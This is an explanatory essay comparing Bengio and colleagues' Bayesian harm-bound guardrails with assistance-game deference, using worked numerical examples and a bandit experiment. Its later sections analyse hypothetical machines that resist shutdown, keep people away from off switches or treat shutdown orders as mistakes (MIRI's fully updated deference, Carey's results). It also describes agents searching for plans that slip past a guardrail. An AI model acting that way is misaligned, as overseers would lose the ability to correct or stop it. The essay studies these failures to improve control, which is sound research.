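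The same holds for any number of theories and for data whose source keeps changing. An observation that the true theory makes improbable raises W sharply, but such observations are proportionally rare, so W never increases on average. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale.

Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to make money by holding. An investor could buy at the starting price and plan to sell if the price ever reached 20 times that. If the chance of the price rising that far were more than one in 20, the plan would make a profit on average, which is impossible, so the chance is at most one in 20. A twentyfold rise in W means the true theory's posterior has fallen to a twentieth of its prior.

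The general result, Proposition 4.2, replaces one in 20 with any small number δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior:

P(τ\* | D) ≥ δ × P(τ\*) at every time

The word "never" means the statement covers the whole future at once, so the risk of failure does not build up as the system keeps running.

The theorem's floor is also close to the best possible. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 10 per cent and its only rival has 90 per cent. A particular first observation has probability 5 per cent under the true theory and 100 per cent under the rival, and the two theories make the same predictions afterwards. There is a 5 per cent chance that this observation occurs. If it does, the true theory's probability drops to about 0.55 per cent and stays there, just above the theorem's floor of 0.5 per cent for δ = 5 per cent.

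### Choosing which theories count

One way to turn this into a harm bound is to take the largest product of posterior and harm, as before, and divide it by δ times the prior of the true theory. The result is valid with probability at least 1 − δ but often too large to be useful. In the jar example, the largest product is 0.024. With a prior of 4 per cent on the true theory and a δ of 5 per cent, the bound on the probability of harm would be 0.024 / 0.002, or 1,200 per cent.

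A better method takes the highest probability of harm among a set of plausible theories. To build the set, it ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a running total of their posteriors. A theory joins the set if its posterior is at least α times the running total up to and including it, where α is the plausibility cutoff. In the jar example, the new recipe has a posterior of 4 per cent and the running total at that point is 99 per cent, so it joins the set if α is 0.02 but not if α is 0.05.

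| Plausibility cutoff (α) | Theories that count | Pessimistic harm bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most probable only | 0% |
| 0.2 | Top two | 2% |
| 0.05 | Top three | 5% |
| 0.02 | Top four | 60% |
| 0.005 | All five | 90% |

A cook who refuses anything above 10 per cent opens the jar at α = 0.05 and leaves it shut at α = 0.02. The average harm estimate for the same jar is 4.3 per cent, so the "pessimistic" bound is lower than the average when α is 0.2 or above. Taking the maximum over theories makes a guardrail more cautious than using the average only if α is small enough to include the theories that predict more harm.

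By Proposition 4.5, α is small enough if it is below δ times the prior of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the pessimistic harm bound for any action. By the share-price argument, the true theory's posterior probably never falls below δ times its prior, so it stays above α. Any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set, because the running total can never exceed 1. The true theory is therefore in the set, so the pessimistic bound, which is the maximum over the set, is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

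The condition is hard to meet in practice because nobody knows the prior of the true theory. If the prior halves with every extra bit of length, a true theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For 95 per cent confidence, α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². The plausible set is finite for any α above zero, but with a cutoff that low, it could be far too large to search. Even for more ordinary values of α, Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They list the search for a cautious theory as an open problem. Another is how to handle theories too large to write out, for which they hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations.

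### What the guarantee covers

Despite these difficulties, the theorem offers something that an ordinary risk estimate does not. Suppose an agent wants to get a plan past the guardrail and searches through a million plans for one with a low estimate. If each estimate came with its own independent chance of error, the search would tend to find the errors. Here, the bound holds for every plan at once as long as the true theory is in the plausible set. The agent can search as long as it likes without finding a plan whose true risk is above its bound. (An engineer's approximation of the bound could still have loopholes.)

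The pessimistic bound also holds whichever theory is true, whereas the average harm estimate is right only across many imagined worlds, with each theory true in a share of them equal to its prior probability. Across those worlds, the average estimate matches how often harm occurs. But a guardrail operates in one world, and nobody picked that world by drawing from the prior. If the prior gave little weight to the true theory, the average can be far too low until there is enough data to settle which theory is true. The pessimistic bound protects against this if α is small enough, which is the best argument for using it despite its drawbacks.

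The theorem bounds the risk of each action, but the risks add up. The probability of any harm over n approved actions is at most δ + n × C. If δ is 1 per cent and C is one in 10,000, the risk over a hundred actions is at most 2 per cent. If C is 10 per cent instead, the bound exceeds 100 per cent after ten actions and no longer limits the risk.

Similar rules have appeared in work on causal models, which describe what causes what. *CIVeX* (2026) describes a checker for AI agents that use language models. In its worst-case version, the checker approves an action only if every candidate causal model predicts, with a statistical margin, that the effect will not be negative. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) includes a rule that permits an action only if it is beneficial under the worst model not yet ruled out. Both guarantees limit the chance that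 the system acts and does harm, not the chance of harm once it has acted. For example, if a checker approves one proposal in a hundred, a guarantee that at most 1 per cent of all proposals are both approved and harmful still allows every approved action to be harmful.

The δ in Bengio and colleagues' theorem limits the probability that the true theory drops out of the plausible set at any point in a run. In runs where it does drop out, the guardrail may approve many more dangerous actions than usual.

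### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a small simulated world where a computer can calculate every posterior exactly. The world is a version of the "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a random reward.

Each of the 10 arms has a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of positions in which both its list and a hidden list of the same length have a one. Rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent has 1,024 theories, one for each possible hidden list, and starts out considering them equally likely. Each reward is evidence about the hidden list and therefore about the other arms.

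If a single reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. That level is near the average reward expected from the best arm, so pursuing high rewards puts the agent at risk, which mimics a business in which profit conflicts with safety. An arm whose average reward equals the explosion level kills the agent half the time, while one whose average is two points lower does so about 2 per cent of the time.

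An episode lasts at most 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated probability of explosion is above C, and if no arms are left, the episode ends. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes:

- one that uses the product rule for independent data, even though the agent's changing behaviour breaks that assumption
- one that uses the pessimistic harm bound, with various values of α
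- one that uses the average harm estimate
- one that cheats by using the true theory.

With the cheating guardrail, the agent almost never died when C was small enough, but it died often when C was 0.1. Even perfect knowledge does not help much if the threshold is too loose, because an agent that takes a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps has a 93 per cent chance of dying.

The agent whose guardrail used the average harm estimate never died when C was small. With larger values of C, it died often and generally earned less than the agent with the cheating guardrail.

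The results for the pessimistic guardrail depended strongly on α. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward, even when C was large. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and the agent died often. Taking more risk earned more reward up to a point, but when C was 0.1 and α was high, the agent began to die too early to collect it. At intermediate values of α, the pessimistic guardrail performed much like the average one, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The product rule was about as conservative as the pessimistic guardrail with a low α.

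So the experiment confirms that α controls caution, but it doesn't show that pessimism is better than averaging with a strict threshold. It was unlikely to, because the simulation picks the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior, which makes the average harm estimate correct by design. A harder test for averaging would use a prior that gives too little weight to the dangerous truths.

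The researchers also checked how often the pessimistic bound was at least as high as the true risk, using an agent that chose arms at random and could not die. With 1,024 equally likely theories, Proposition 4.5 guarantees this at least 1 − 1,024α of the time, which is about 90 per cent for α = 0.0001. Once α is above roughly 0.001, the proposition guarantees nothing. In the simulation, the bound held much more often than guaranteed when α was large.

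A guardrail can have a high overall success rate and still fail on the actions that matter most. For actions with a true risk of 50 per cent, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. It did well overall because it overestimated the risk of safer actions.

### From a bound to a working guardrail

In their 2025 research plan for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for checking another AI system's output:

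1. Scientist AI works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed output breaks the rule under at least one of them.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold, the guardrail rejects the output.

Suppose a company tells an AI assistant not to harm its customers, and the assistant proposes to sell their addresses. There is a 70 per cent chance that "harm" covers only injury and financial loss, and a 30 per cent chance that it also covers loss of privacy. The sale breaks the rule if and only if loss of privacy counts as harm. Averaging over the two meanings therefore gives a 30 per cent chance that the sale breaks the rule, but the chance that it breaks the rule under at least one plausible meaning is 100 per cent.

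Read literally, the procedure is therefore strict about what the rule might mean, but its treatment of theories about the world is less clear. The plan presents averaging over all plausible explanations, instead of betting on one, as a strength of the Bayesian approach. In the same passage, it proposes rejecting actions that are dangerous under only some plausible interpretations of a safety rule. An average would reject those actions only if the interpretations had enough weight to push it over the threshold. The plan uses no equations and does not specify whether to rely on the average or reject any action that is dangerous under some plausible interpretation.

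After rejecting an action, the system can hand the case to a human or fall back on a simpler AI with narrower limits. When the stakes are high, a second copy of Scientist AI can check the one reviewing the action.

The plan also has the guardrail reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, so if X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero and any answer fits. For example, someone might ask whether an experiment is safe assuming that a certain reaction gives off no heat, when it always does. A predictor could give any number without contradicting its data, and an AI looking for a loophole could use that number to get a dangerous plan approved.

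Since a neural network will only approximate the right probabilities, Bengio and colleagues suggest putting a confidence interval around each estimate and tightening the threshold when the interval is wide. They also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. They would build one in the short term by training an existing language model to explain what might go wrong, but in the long term they want to train a predictor from scratch, to avoid the human-like goals that a model might pick up by imitating people.

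Bengio also thinks this approach could become safer with scale, whereas in most accounts of AI catastrophe the danger grows as systems become more powerful. A network that approximates a Bayesian posterior should get closer to the correct probabilities with more computing power, even without more data, so the harm bounds could become tighter. This will happen only if the training method converges and the agent the guardrail checks does not improve faster than the network.

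### The 2026 guardrail relies on the average

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues at LawZero and several other institutions precisely defined the guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The designers first specify a harmful event, H, and the predictor estimates its probability if the answer is released and if it is withheld. Both estimates are predictions about an intervention, so they concern what releasing the answer would cause, not merely what tends to accompany its release.

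The guardrail then compares the two estimates in log-odds. For an event with probability p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, the system withholds it. If releasing it would make harm less likely, the system counts the increase as zero.

This scale measures how many times larger the odds become. The same rise of one percentage point can therefore be large or small:

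| Probability of harm if withheld | Probability of harm if released | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.41 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.11 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the answer in the top two cases and release it in the last.

This rule no longer takes a maximum over theories, since the predictor approximates the posterior average. The 2026 paper does take a maximum in its main theorem, which concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. That maximum is over groups of predictors with similar training error and is unrelated to disagreement among theories.

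The guardrail therefore relies mainly on the average, but the log-odds scale restores some of the lost caution. Suppose the cook's guest has a 0.1 per cent chance of a reaction even if the jar stays shut. With the average estimate for the jar, opening it raises that chance to about 4.4 per cent. A guardrail that refuses only above 10 per cent would allow this. But the odds become 46 times larger, which raises the log-odds by 3.8, so a guardrail with a log-odds threshold of 0.5 would keep the jar shut. If the guest already had a 20 per cent chance of a reaction from the rest of the meal, opening the same jar would raise the log-odds by only 0.2, and this guardrail would allow it. The rule is therefore stricter when withholding is very safe than when a good deal of harm is likely anyway.

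Averaging also avoids the run-time search for the worst plausible theory, since a trained network can estimate the probability of harm directly. But the guarantee is weaker, because the 2026 argument limits the probability of harm under the posterior, whereas Proposition 4.5 limits it under the true theory. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. If the true theory has a posterior probability of 1 per cent and is the only one that predicts disaster, a perfect predictor will estimate the risk at about 1 per cent. The paper recommends a cautious threshold to allow for the network's error in approximating the posterior, but this margin is not designed to cover a misleading posterior.

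Readers who compare the papers should also know that both use the letter α, for different things.

| | Pessimistic guardrail, 2024 | LawZero guardrail, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm estimate | Highest among plausible theories | Average over theories |
| Condition for refusal | Estimate is above C | Log-odds rise by α or more compared with withholding |
| Meaning of α | How improbable a theory may be and still count | How large a rise in risk triggers refusal |
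| Safety claim is relative to | The true theory | The posterior |

In both cases a smaller α means more caution. But the 2026 α has the function that C had before, and the new rule has no counterpart to the old α.

The new rule also judges one answer at a time, and many small increases in risk can combine into a large one. If a hundred answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and these increases added up, the log-odds would rise by 10, turning a one-in-a-million chance of harm into about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the extra risk from the whole deployment. They do not prove that the rule for single answers keeps the system within that limit. For a deployment of fixed length, they suggest dividing the limit among the answers, which requires showing how the individual risks combine.

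## One decision worked under both rules

In this invented example, an AI system that manages a company's storage proposes to delete a large folder of old files. If copies of the files exist elsewhere, deleting the folder frees space, which is worth 10 to the company. If the folder holds the only copies, deleting it destroys records the company needs, which is worth −40. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0.

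The machine therefore has a harmless theory, that copies exist, and a harmful theory, that they don't. It initially gives the harmful theory a probability of 10 per cent. The office manager knows which theory is true but is busy and clicks the wrong button with probability e. This probability is the same whether the deletion is good or bad, as in the simplest model of Wängberg and colleagues, where the human picks the better option with a fixed probability.

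The machine then searches the backup server and finds a folder with the same name. If copies exist, the server always has such a folder. If they don't, there is still a 1 in 11 chance that it has one, because a failed backup can leave an empty folder behind. Multiplying each theory's prior by its likelihood gives 0.1 × 1/11 ≈ 0.009 for the harmful theory and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the harmless one, so by Bayes' rule the harmful theory's posterior probability is 1 per cent.

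Both designs can use this doubt. An assistance game treats it as doubt about whether the deletion is worth 10 or −40 to the company, while a guardrail treats it as doubt about which theory of the world is true.

### A machine that can ask the manager

Under the deference rule, the machine compares three expected utilities. Before the search, they are:

- **Delete at once:** 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5
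- **Ask the manager:** 0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 40 = 9 − 13e
- **Drop the plan:** 0

Asking is better than deleting at once if e is below 4/13, or about 31 per cent. If the manager clicks the wrong button one time in ten, asking is worth 7.7, so the deference incentive is 2.7 and the machine asks. Asking cuts the chance of losing the records from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

After the search, deleting at once is worth 9.5 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.3e, so asking is now better only if e is below about 3.9 per cent. With the same manager, asking is worth 8.87. The deference incentive is therefore −0.63, and the machine deletes the folder without asking.

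More generally, if the harmful theory has probability p, asking is better than deleting at once when e is below 4p / (1 + 3p). With this manager, the machine acts alone when p is below 2.7 per cent, asks when p is between 2.7 and about 69 per cent, and drops the plan when p is higher.

The machine estimates a 1 per cent chance of losing the records both before and after the search. The search makes the theory that deletion is harmful ten times less probable, but the machine then stops checking with the manager, who would have caught nine in ten harmful deletions. The company still gains, because the manager no longer stops good deletions by mistake.

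Once the machine is fairly confident that a deletion is harmless, it has more reason to consult a lenient manager than a strict one. After the search, asking can prevent an expected loss of at most 0.01 × 40 = 0.4. A manager who stops one harmless deletion in ten loses the company an expected 0.1 × 9.9 = 0.99, so the machine would bypass that manager even if they caught every harmful deletion. But it would ask a manager who never stopped a harmless deletion, even if they let half the harmful ones through, because asking would then be worth 9.7.

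The noisily rational human in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model behaves much like the strict manager. If such a person stops a deletion worth 10 one time in ten, the formula implies they would allow a deletion worth −40 only about once in 6,600 times. After the search, the machine would bypass this person too.

### The same deletion at a guardrail

Now suppose a guardrail checks the machine's proposals, and the machine deletes the folder whenever the guardrail allows it. The harm threshold, C, is 5 per cent.

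Deleting the folder would certainly do harm if the harmful theory is true and no harm if the harmless theory is true, so the average harm estimate equals the probability of the harmful theory. That probability is 10 per cent before the search, so a guardrail that uses the average blocks the deletion. After the search it is 1 per cent, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

The pessimistic guardrail also needs a plausibility cutoff, α. For 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), α must be below 0.05 times the prior of the true theory. The designers don't know which theory is true, so they have to allow for the less probable one. Its prior is 0.1, so α must be below 0.005, and they choose 0.004.

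After the search, the harmful theory's posterior is 1 per cent, which is still above the cutoff, so the theory counts. Since it predicts certain harm, the pessimistic bound is 100 per cent and the guardrail blocks the deletion. The guardrail will keep blocking it unless further evidence brings the theory's posterior below 0.4 per cent.

The pessimistic bound is now 100 times the average estimate. Bengio lists this kind of overcaution as an open problem, asking how to avoid underestimating the probability of harm without massively overestimating it.

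The 2026 guardrail of Bengio and colleagues would probably block the deletion after the search too, even though it uses the average. In this example, doing nothing has no chance of causing harm, so deleting the folder would raise the log-odds of harm by an infinite amount. To avoid that, the guardrail raises any probability below a small floor to the floor. With a floor of 0.01 per cent, deleting the folder raises the log-odds by 4.6. If the guardrail blocks any action that raises them by 0.5 or more, it would allow the deletion only if the floor were above about 0.6 per cent.

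### What happens under each theory

The table gives the result of each rule when the manager is wrong one time in ten.

| Situation | Deference | Average guardrail | Pessimistic guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search, copies exist | Asks: 9 on average | Blocks: 0 | Blocks: 0 |
| Before the search, no copies exist | Asks: −4 on average | Blocks: 0 | Blocks: 0 |
| After the search, copies exist | Deletes: 10 | Allows: 10 | Blocks: 0 |
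| After the search, no copies exist | Deletes: −40 | Allows: −40 | Blocks: 0 |

After the search, only the pessimistic guardrail saves the records if no copies exist. If copies do exist, the company loses 10 under the guardrail, whether before or after the search.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how far the company can trust the 1 per cent figure. Suppose it has 100 such folders, all with the same reassuring search result. If the figure is right, about 99 of them have copies. Deleting all 100 would gain 990 from those 99 and lose 40 on the other one, for a total of 950. The pessimistic guardrail blocks every deletion, for a total of 0. Blocking would be better only if a bad deletion lost more than 990, or if more than 20 of the 100 folders had no copies.

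An error that large is possible if the machine's prior was badly wrong, and the pessimistic bound is meant for that case. But if the prior was roughly right, the guardrail is far too cautious for a decision with these stakes.

As a compromise between acting and refusing, Bengio and colleagues allow their guardrail to hand risky cases to a human. If the pessimistic guardrail in this example sent all 100 folders to the manager, the expected number of folders lost would fall from 1 to 0.1. The expected value would be 887, which is 63 less than if the machine deleted them all, but outright refusal would lose far more. And if the 1 per cent figure turned out to be wrong, the manager would still catch nine in ten of the harmful deletions.

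### How the rules differ

| | Deference | Average guardrail | Pessimistic guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule compares | Expected utility of acting, asking and stopping | Average harm estimate with C | Highest harm estimate among plausible theories with C |
| Do benefits count? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the rule need a human at that moment? | Yes, when asking is best | No | No |
| What determines the level of caution? | The machine's beliefs and the utilities | C, which designers set | C and α, which designers set |
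| When does the deletion go ahead without the manager? | Harmful theory below 2.7% | Harmful theory at 5% or less | Harmful theory below 0.4% |

If freeing up the space were worth 100 instead of 10, a machine using the deference rule would delete the folder without asking even before the search, despite a 10 per cent chance of destroying the records. Deleting at once would be worth 86 and asking 80.6, because with a larger benefit more is lost when the manager stops a good deletion by mistake.

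Neither guardrail's decision would change, because both depend only on the probability of harm. Since they ignore benefits, they can block a very valuable action because of a modest risk, but nobody can get a dangerous plan approved by exaggerating how much good it would do.

The size of the harm matters too. Suppose the files are the company's only record of what its customers owe, and losing them is worth −4,000. After the search, deleting at once is worth −30.1 and asking is worth 4.9, so the machine asks the manager again. Before the search, even asking is worth −31.9, because a manager who is wrong one time in ten is too unreliable when the possible loss is this large. The machine drops the plan, so an assistance game can also lead to refusal.

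With C still at 5 per cent, the average guardrail would allow the deletion after the search, as it did when the loss was 40. C is a threshold on the probability of harm, so designers have to lower it themselves when the possible harm is worse. The pessimistic guardrail would block the deletion as before.

Another option is to limit expected harm, which is the probability of harm times its size. After the search, expected harm is 0.4 for the ordinary files and 40 for the customer records, so a limit of 2 would allow the first deletion and block the second. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as a common measure for deciding how widely companies should release AI models. It estimates that as of June 2026, public access to the most advanced models exceeded the acceptable level of expected harm from cyberattacks, and only internal use was clearly below the limit.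 The paper treats these estimates as provisional and calls for replacing its assumed probabilities with ones based on historical data and audits of safeguards.

### Who has to be there and who sets the caution

The deference rule works only if the machine can reach the manager. If the manager is on holiday and the decision can't wait, the machine has to choose between deleting the folder, which is worth 5 before the search, and dropping the plan, which is worth 0. Doubt alone does not make it cautious, so it picks the higher value and deletes the folder. Both guardrails would block the deletion whether or not the manager was there.

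The guardrails depend on decisions that people make in advance, including what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues (2026) note that with a stricter limit on the risk of the whole deployment, more of the predictors that training might produce count as dangerous. This can weaken their guarantee that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one. They do not say where the limit should be.

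Under the deference rule, the machine's probabilities and the utilities determine how reliable the manager must be. They give the limits of 31 per cent before the search and 3.9 per cent after it. Designers who want more caution have to change the probabilities or the utilities. They could, for example, program the machine to treat the search result as only three times more likely if copies exist, instead of 11 times. The harmful theory's posterior probability would then be 3.6 per cent, and the machine would still ask the manager.

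If the original figure was right, this extra caution lowers the expected value from 9.5 to 8.87. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the same kind of change in a version of the off-switch game where the robot gets a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The robot was most valuable to customers when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait for the human but eventually reduced its value. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

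## Whether the protection lasts as the machine learns

In the file-deletion example, a single reassuring search made the deferring machine stop asking the manager and made the average guardrail allow the deletion. A machine that works beside people for years will see far more evidence than that. If its safety comes from doubt, it could lose that safety as it learns.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game with a rational human, the robot's incentive to defer is never negative, but it shrinks to zero as the robot's uncertainty shrinks. Suppose Rob's estimate for the hotel is 10 and Alice is a perfect judge. If the standard deviation of Rob's belief is 30, he gains 7.6 by asking her. The gain falls to 0.8 if the standard deviation is 10, and to 0.04 if it is 5. With a gain that small, a slight delay or a rare mistake by Alice would be enough to make Rob book without her.

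Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, think the trouble starts long before the machine has finished learning. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates their argument with a machine that considers three utility functions equally likely.

Suppose a town puts such a machine in charge of a piece of land. The residents want a playing field, a vegetable garden or a wood, and the machine doesn't know which. It starts on a playing field, and the residents go to switch it off. The machine takes this as evidence against the playing field and now gives the garden and the wood a 50 per cent chance each.

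For the machine, giving all the land to the right use is worth 100, giving it all to the wrong use is worth 0, and splitting it is worth 50. The residents are slower and clumsier than the machine, but they know what they want, so the result is worth 60 if they switch it off and do the work themselves. So far, the machine has reason to defer, because letting them switch it off leads to a better result than splitting the land.

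But the machine can also keep the residents away from the switch, find out whether they want a garden or a wood, and then build the one they want. That is worth 100 if its research is always right and 80 if it is right four times in five, and both are better than 60. The residents' knowledge gave the machine a reason to defer, but the machine can get that knowledge without being switched off.

The machine can also foresee this. On the first day, it doesn't know what it will eventually build, but it knows it will be better informed later, so it already has a reason to protect its switch. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be about as willing to accept correction at the start as after seeing all the evidence.

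If a designer tried to preserve the protection by making the machine believe that it cannot learn what people want by watching them, the machine would lose its reason to defer, which depends on people's behaviour being a guide to their wishes. Once the machine decides that no further evidence is available, it averages over its remaining uncertainty and acts as though it had a single fixed utility function. It would also resist attempts to edit its prior, because a different prior would lead it to a different goal.

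Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation at the end of their off-switch paper. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. They write that if the robot had another source, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

The hotel example shows when this would be worthwhile. Suppose Alice gives the right answer four times in five. Rob then expects 12.8 from asking her and 10 from booking outright. Suppose also that her old emails would reveal for certain whether the hotel suits her. Reading them and then deciding is worth 18, minus the effort of reading, and disabling the switch first ensures that she doesn't stop a good booking by mistake. If Alice never made mistakes, asking her would also be worth 18 and Rob would have no reason to bypass her. The loophole therefore exists when the machine can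 find a better guide to a person's interests than that person's own decision.

### A machine with a mistake in its values

Fully updated deference does no harm if the machine has learned the right thing. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied machines that cannot learn the right thing because a programmer has made an error. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for an assistance game.)

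In Carey's simplest game, a machine chooses between a safe plan and a risky one. The risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, the programmers have typed the formula with a plus sign instead of the minus.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 1 | 1 |
| Risky plan, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky plan, value under the faulty formula | 2 | 54 |

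The faulty machine is unsure about θ, as an assistance game requires, but its uncertainty makes no difference because it rates the risky plan higher in both columns. It chooses that plan whatever the human recommends. In half of these cases θ is 1, so the human has a 5 per cent chance of losing 50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, and the other outcomes cannot offset the loss because none is worth more than 2.

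Carey then adds an off switch that the human can use once the risky plan is under way. Switching off is worth 0, while under the faulty formula continuing is always worth at least 2, so a sensible person would never order a shutdown. The machine's model of people allows for occasional mistakes, so the machine treats the order as a mistake and continues.

If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey shutdown orders, the human can avoid an expected loss by first recommending the safe plan and then ordering a shutdown if the machine ignores the advice. A working machine yields 1 and a faulty one, once switched off, yields 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the machine can reach its goal without going through the switch, a faulty machine will do so, and the expected loss returns.

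One obvious repair is to give the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then a machine that works properly also shuts down and achieves nothing. Another, utility indifference, gives the machine exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's version, the machine then leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the switch if doing so brings a small benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

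This is consistent with Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper. The theorem compares options using the robot's own beliefs, and the faulty machine assigns zero probability to the risky plan being bad, so it calculates that the human's veto prevents no losses. The theorem's guarantee that deference is also good for the human holds only if those beliefs are correct.

A wrong prior has the same effect. Suppose the formula is right but the machine gives θ = 1 a probability of zero. It is then certain that the risky plan is worth 2, and it ignores the order to stop in exactly the cases where stopping would save 50.

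Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed a check for bad models, in which the machine obeys the human for a fixed number of steps and then tests whether its model would have predicted the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, it obeys from then on. Carey gives a counterexample in which the machine's software treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The machine predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the check and then performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the machine will never obey an order to shut down.

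Carey argues that an off switch shouldn't depend on the designers having made no mistakes, since it is mainly needed when they have made one. He wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the prior or the reward formula is wrong. The machine would also need a reason to keep the module, and his examples show that this is hard to ensure. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accepts his result and suggests experimenting with ways to make machines correctable that don't rely on uncertainty about reward.

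### Do Russell's replies answer Carey?

Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in an exchange on a blog, Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley.)

The blog's example was a machine that has learned to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Once it has asked people what the colour is, it has no further use for them. Russell replied that the machine could reach this state only if somebody gave it a prior in which people want paperclips in one of three colours and anything else has zero probability. A properly designed machine, he argued, would start with a weak prior and narrow it gradually. As long as it could still learn something, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He said that absolute certainty about something absolutely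 wrong "should never happen".

Russell also addressed the possibility that a machine would avoid shutdown in order to learn more. He treated "do nothing, keep observing" as a proposal like any other. It is no concern if it is guaranteed to be harmless, but if it might do harm, for instance because the machine is blocking a railway line, the machine has the usual reason to ask first.

In the example of the town's land, this reply works if the residents understand the plan. Letting the machine finish its research is worth 100 and switching it off is worth 60, so well-informed residents would let it continue. If they still try to switch it off, a machine with a broad prior should conclude that its plan is probably worse than it thought. A machine whose narrow prior excludes that possibility can only conclude, as Carey's faulty machine does, that the residents are making a mistake.

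If the machine has learned what people want, they lose nothing when it stops deferring. Russell extended this point to near misses. Suppose the prior leaves out the true utility function but includes one so close that pursuing it gives people 99.9 per cent of the benefit. They would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. This is right when closeness is measured by results, but a formula can be nearly correct as written and still produce bad results. Carey's faulty formula differs from the correct one by a single sign and leads to a loss of 50.

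Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops asking once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth the effort of gathering, which can happen before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave the machine's average utility function far from human values at that point. If somebody did find a perfect rule, the machine would do what people want but still wouldn't let them change the rule. Astral Codex Ten identified the central question as whether a machine can end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nothing can correct.

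A broad prior fixes Carey's sign error if the prior includes it. Suppose the faulty machine gives a 1 per cent probability to its formula having the wrong sign, and that people always order a shutdown when carrying on would be worth −50 to them, and otherwise do so by mistake once in 300 times. When the order comes, the probability that carrying on would be that bad rises from 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. The expected value of carrying on is now about −19, so the machine obeys. A 1 per cent probability is enough because a shutdown order is strong evidence once the prior includes an error that would explain it.

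But somebody has to think of the error and include it. Carey argues that a machine would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable, so programmers would have to use shortcuts, which can also contain errors. A broader prior over human wishes would not help a machine that mistakes one action for another. Russell's replies address doubt that is too narrow, but they do not answer Carey's case for a separate shutdown mechanism.

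The machine's prior may also lack the true utility function because no such function exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values have no common measure. If a person cannot weigh loyalty against liberty on any single scale, no utility function describes what they want, and every candidate in the machine's prior is wrong. The machine's uncertainty about which function a person has does not cover the possibility that they have none. Even a function that fits a person's past behaviour may stop fitting once the machine changes the world they act in.

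Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the different sort of doubt that MIRI's researchers want. The machine would accept that its whole formula for learning from its programmers may be wrong, and would let them correct it for that reason. Nobody has shown how to build such a machine. If the designers write the doubt down as a probability, the machine will update it and average over it like any other uncertainty.

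### How a guardrail loses its caution

Learning also makes a guardrail less cautious, as its designers intend. A cook who learns that the unlabelled jar came from a peanut-free factory should open it. With independent data, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1. Once it passes 1 − α, every other theory falls below the plausibility cutoff, and the pessimistic harm bound equals the true probability of harm. In the file-deletion example, α was 0.004, so the threshold is 99.6 per cent.

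The true theory keeps its place among the theories that count as the machine learns. As the share-price argument showed, its posterior probably never falls below δ times its prior. This is a fact about Bayesian learning, so it also applies to a machine in an assistance game whose prior includes the true utility function. The two designs differ in how they treat a true theory that has become improbable.

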